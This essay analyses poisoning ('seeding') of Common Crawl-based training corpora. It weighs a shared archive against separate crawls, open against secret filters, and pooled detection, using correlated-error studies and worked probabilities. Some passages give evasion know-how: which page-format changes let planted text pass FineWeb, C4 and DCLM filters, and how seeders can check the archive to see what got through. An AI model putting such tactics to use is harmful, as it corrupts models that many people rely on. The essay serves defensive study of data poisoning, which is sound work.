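Models from different companies tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The study suggests overlapping training data as one possible cause, along with similar designs and training on human feedback. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate more strongly between accurate models and between models from the same developer.

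Neither result isolates the effect of Common Crawl. Many models also get hard questions wrong regardless of their training data, and Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, shows that estimates of excess agreement can change drastically depending on how often one assumes independent models would agree.

### Replies to the argument

Bruce Schneier, one of the seven experts, later found three flaws in their case. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he pointed out that computers with the same operating system still differed in their firewalls, antivirus programs and updates, so the Storm worm had infected only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Corpora made from Common Crawl differ similarly, since each pipeline keeps different pages.

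He also thought the report had played down the cost of diversity. One system secured by experts may be safer than two maintained by less skilled staff. Dave Aucsmith had made a related point in *Monoculture*, a 2003 exchange with Geer, noting that airlines don't guard against design defects by buying as many types of aircraft as possible.

Schneier's last objection was that running two or three systems adds little protection, and may even make a network less safe, because an attacker can get in through a flaw in any of them. Bradner doubted that anyone could find more than three realistic alternatives for personal computers. Developers who want free web text also have few alternatives, since so many open datasets derive from Common Crawl.

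The comparison with worms is also imperfect. A worm spreads by itself within hours or days, while defenders may have months to find a planted comment before anyone trains on it.

Geer and colleagues made an exception for targets that are unique and valuable, such as air traffic control systems, because defenders know where they are and can concentrate on protecting them. Common Crawl is more like these targets than like a billion home computers. Schneier quoted Mark Twain's advice to put all your eggs in one basket and "guard that basket," but nobody seems to be guarding Common Crawl against seeding. In his exchange with Aucsmith, Geer wrote that monocultures need ever more fertilizer, pesticide and surveillance. A common archive without surveillance has the weakness of a monoculture and lacks the main protection that would compensate for it.

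The US Air Force faced this choice in 2007, when it planned to put almost identical software on its new desktop computers. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Fred Schneider, 2008) reports that experts who met to consider the plan advised going ahead. They believed, though they had no data to confirm it, that most attacks exploited badly configured machines, and one carefully prepared configuration would prevent many of those attacks.

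The experts expected attackers to respond by looking for flaws in the software itself, which would then be the same everywhere. They therefore recommended artificial diversity, in which each computer randomly varies details of its copy of a program, such as where it stores data in memory. The program still works as before, but an attack written for one copy will usually crash another instead of taking control of it. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) called a monoculture with automated diversity "a very sensible defense."

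Developers could do something similar by keeping the common archive and varying the detectors they run on it. The Air Force report also says that artificial diversity protects only with some probability and depends on keeping the random choices secret.

### Harm without an attacker

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing a good tool can make a group worse off even if nobody attacks the tool. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same candidates. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

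If both firms use the same algorithm, whichever hires later has to take the second-ranked candidate. If both use people instead, the later firm gets a separate opinion, and its top candidate may still be available. Under certain conditions, each firm does better using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

The loss can be very small. In one example with three firms and four candidates, the average quality of a hire was about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with people. In another, the firms lost about 4 percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) studies a more general version with any number of firms and sources of advice. It proves that when each firm chooses what is best for itself, the total value of the people hired is at least half what the best set of choices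 would achieve.

This mechanism doesn't carry over directly to training text, because only one firm can hire a given candidate, while any number of developers can train on the same page. Still, the filter that suits each developer best may not be best for the public if everyone uses it. If a popular filter wrongly removes good medical pages, for example, the models built on its output share the same gap, so none of them can make up for what the others lack.

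The guarantee of at least half also depends on each source being more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. A systematically biased source can break this condition, which weakens or removes the guarantee. A successful seeding campaign would create this kind of bias about its chosen subject, so the result offers little reassurance against seeding.

### What a common record offers

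Zhang and colleagues could trace junk text from a Reddit post to a finished corpus because Common Crawl publishes both an index and the archived pages. They began with 173 possible addresses, kept the eight that Reddit users had disclosed as serving generated text, and downloaded every archived page from those eight. The Nepenthes page they found in FineWeb had the same timestamp, to the second, as the Common Crawl capture, so they could tell that both copies came from the same visit.

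A university team, a journalist or a small developer can search a Common Crawl snapshot for seeded text, and anyone can check the result against the same stored copy. The finding is also useful to every developer who downloaded that snapshot. Outsiders could not do the same with the AI companies' own crawls, because the companies publish neither what they fetch nor what they store.

Seeders can use the archive too. Someone who has posted thousands of comments can look up which pages CCBot captured afterward, then search FineWeb to see which comments passed the filters. They can repeat what worked in time for the next monthly crawl. The archive helps both sides, but searching it is easier for a seeder, who already knows what to look for, than for a defender, who has to find an unknown campaign among billions of pages.

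### Ten developers and one campaign

An invented example shows why sharing results matters more than sharing a source. Suppose ten developers use the same archive, and a campaign will influence any model whose developer fails to remove it. Each developer has a 30 percent chance of spotting the campaign and, if it does, removes all of it.

If the developers check separately and tell nobody, the campaign reaches an average of 10 × 0.7 = 7 models. It reaches all ten only if every developer misses it, which has a probability of

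0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percent.

If ten developers filter Common Crawl independently and each has a 30 percent chance of catching seeded text, an average of seven will miss it. If they all use one filter with the same 30 percent chance, the average is still seven, but either all ten catch the text or all ten miss it. If they check separately and share what they find before anyone trains, one discovery protects all ten.

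| Arrangement | Average number of models reached | Chance of reaching all ten | Chance of reaching none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks, nothing shared | 7 | 2.8% | 0.0006% |
| One common filter | 7 | 70% | 30% |
| Separate checks, results shared | 0.28 | 2.8% | 97.2% |

Whether a common filter is worse than separate checks depends on the kind of harm. With separate checks, about three of the ten models stay clean, so a careful user who compares chatbots might notice that they disagree about Citroëns. With a common filter, 70 percent of campaigns leave no clean model for comparison. But a common filter does better against a seeder who needs to influence only one model. It would stop that seeder 30 percent of the time, whereas with separate checks at least one developer will almost certainly miss the campaign.

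A common filter could also be better than any filter the developers would build alone, for the same reason that the Air Force experts favored one well-prepared configuration. If its chance of spotting a campaign is above 30 percent, the average falls below seven. But it would have to catch 97 percent of campaigns to match ten separate checks with shared results.

The last row of the table looks so good because the example assumes that the checks fail independently, that warnings arrive in time, and that seeders don't adapt. None of these assumptions is likely to hold completely.

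### How pooling weakens

Suppose seeders test their text against published filters until each developer's chance of spotting it falls from 30 to 5 percent. All ten now miss it with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Pooled checks would let 60 percent of campaigns through. A campaign would reach an average of 6 models instead of 9.5, which is still an improvement, but a far smaller one than before.

The checks may also fail together. Software engineers ran into this problem when they tried to improve reliability by having several teams write the same program. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a recent repeat of the classic experiment, in which AI coding agents wrote 48 versions of one program and many shared failures. It also cites a study in which a majority vote among five AI-written programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

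If developers use language models to look for planted text, their detectors may have similar blind spots. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten language-model judges choose the better of two answers and measured how often the judges made the same mistakes. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

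n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5,

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation.

It would be a mistake to put 3.5 into the ten-developer example in place of ten. The formula describes how much the judges' average error rate varies, and Hossain and colleagues warn that 3.5 independent judges could not replace the full group. A simple alternative is to suppose that the ten checks behave as a single check one-fifth of the time and independently otherwise, which gives a correlation of 0.2. The chance that all ten miss a campaign is then

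0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.028 ≈ 0.16.

In this simple model, misses rise from 2.8 to about 16 percent. The strongest judges made the most similar errors, with an average correlation of 0.56 among GPT, Claude and Grok models. The same correlation across all ten developers would raise misses to about 40 percent. Real checks could fail together in other patterns, so these figures are illustrations rather than forecasts.

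*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families supplied only about two independent votes' worth of information when they judged how pairs of sentences were related. The first five models supplied 90 percent of that information.

Those panels decided by majority, but a pool of developers would not have to, because one developer's discovery is enough if somebody can confirm it. In the main part of Kohli's study, the majority was right on 72 percent of 1,000 items, but all nine judges were wrong on only 51, so at least one was right about 95 percent of the time. Independent judges would almost never have all been wrong together, so correlation made shared failures more common. Even so, all nine judges failed together far less often than a typical judge erred, which was roughly 32 percent of the time.

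Acting on a single developer's report has a cost too. If each of ten detectors wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent sites, and their mistakes are independent, at least one detector will flag

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10 percent

of those sites. Without a review, all ten developers would drop them. A pool that responds to every alarm therefore needs a good way of checking alarms.

Late warnings leave developers who have already finished training with only their own checks. Suppose half of the ten developers finish before anyone shares a result. The campaign reaches an average of 3.5 of those five models. The other five get the pool's full protection, which brings the total to about 3.6 models instead of 0.28. Such a delay is realistic. Common Crawl captured the Nepenthes page in early 2025, and Zhang and colleagues reported it in FineWeb more than a year later. By then, anyone could have downloaded the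 corpus and trained on it.

### Should filters be open or secret?

Graf and colleagues warn that when projects such as Olmo, DCLM and FineWeb publish their sources and filtering tools, they give attackers information they can use to refine their text. How much this helps attackers is still uncertain, and the best evidence is mixed.

Testing can help a lot with pages that a seeder controls. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the page format of the homemade tarpit, filled it with meaningless text, then changed one feature at a time.

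| Page format | Survived FineWeb | Survived C4 | Survived DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original format | 91.9% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| No punctuation at the ends of paragraphs | 16.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Shorter paragraphs | 0.3% | 17.9% | 4.4% |
| Sixty links on each page instead of five | 91.9% | 28.6% | 0.0% |

Adding a period to the end of each paragraph raised survival in FineWeb from 16.4 to 91.9 percent. A seeder who could run the filters would quickly discover this change, which might never occur to someone without access to them.

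The same test shows why varied filters help defenders. Shorter paragraphs were the only change that got any pages past DCLM's filters, but they reduced survival in FineWeb almost to zero. A seeder trying to reach both corpora would have to write different pages for each or find a format that passes both sets of filters.

Testing helped much less with comments on other people's pages, where Graf and colleagues revised them repeatedly without significantly raising the survival rate. The seeder hardly needed the help, since even a comment saying that gravity does not exist in Australia passed.

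Secrecy would therefore do little to protect today's quality filters against comments, because those filters aren't designed to detect planted claims. It would matter more for a detector built to find seeding. If the detector is secret, a seeder can't test comments on it and may have to wait for the developer to release a model, then infer from the model's answers whether the comments got through. That test would be noisy, since a campaign can survive the filters and still have no visible effect.

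Secrecy also hides weaknesses from people who might report them. Researchers found gaps in the FineWeb and Dolma 3 filters because they could run the filters themselves. Nobody outside a closed company can do the same with its pipeline, so a poor detector there may go unnoticed for years.

Developers could get much of the benefit of both approaches by sharing results and keeping some of the detectors private. Return to the case where testing reduces a detector's chance from 30 to 5 percent. If five developers publish their detectors and the other five keep theirs secret, the chance that all ten miss a campaign is

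0.95⁵ × 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.13.

The miss rate falls from 60 percent to 13 percent. Outsiders can still inspect and improve the five open detectors, and small developers can use them without joining a private group.

The private detectors need to work in different ways, because ten companies that put similar questions to similar language models would miss many of the same attacks. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models had an average correlation of only 0.07 with those of much weaker open models. Adding five of the weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, although the three best judges by themselves were slightly more accurate than the mixed panel. Detectors that use different evidence, such as links, account names or wording, might have even less correlated errors.

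Sharing results can still reveal something about a secret detector. A seeder could plant comments in twenty styles and see which ones appear on a shared list. Developers can make this harder by releasing entries in batches after a delay. They can also randomly vary what they check, much as the Air Force experts wanted each computer to scramble its own copy of a program. Varying the checks would make the seeder's feedback less reliable, but it wouldn't help detect evidence that none of the checks cover.

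### If each developer crawled for itself

Separate crawls would give developers some protection against text that appears only briefly. Suppose a moderator deletes a comment after two days, so that each crawler has a 20 percent chance of capturing it. If ten developers all rely on Common Crawl, there is a 20 percent chance that all of them get the comment. If they each run an independent crawler, an average of two get it, and it will almost never reach all ten.

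The protection largely disappears when a seeder posts many comments. If there are 5,000 such comments, each crawler captures about 1,000, so the ten developers have different comments but nearly the same amount of planted text. Comments that stay up for months, or pages on a seeder's own site, could reach every crawler that visits them.

Separate crawlers would also visit different pages, so a small campaign could miss some of the crawlers. But AI companies all want well-written pages that other sites link to, so their crawlers would probably visit many of the same sites.

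Using more than one crawler would help against sites that serve crawlers different text from what people see. A site that uses Poison Fountain, for example, can show human visitors a normal page and send crawlers junk. When everyone depends on CCBot, a site owner has to deceive only one crawler. If several crawlers fetched the same page under different names and got different versions, the mismatch could expose the deception. But developers would have to compare their copies, which companies that keep their crawls secret don't do.

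Defenders would lose more than seeders from a complete switch to private crawls. Suppose a developer reports 4,000 planted comments and the seeder then deletes them. A reviewer can still check the report against the pages stored in Common Crawl. If all crawls were private, other developers would have to trust the report or ask for copies that the developer may not want to admit having, and universities and journalists could not check it at all. Small developers would also have to pay for their own crawlers or buy text from a larger company. If many of them bought from the same company, they would again depend on a common source, but one that outsiders could not inspect.

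Developers with their own crawlers can train on their own pages and still use Common Crawl as a reference, searching it for seeding campaigns and looking up suspicious pages that their own crawler has found. This keeps some variety in what models learn without giving up the public record. Searching Common Crawl would miss planted text that only a private crawler had captured, and somebody would still have to do the search.
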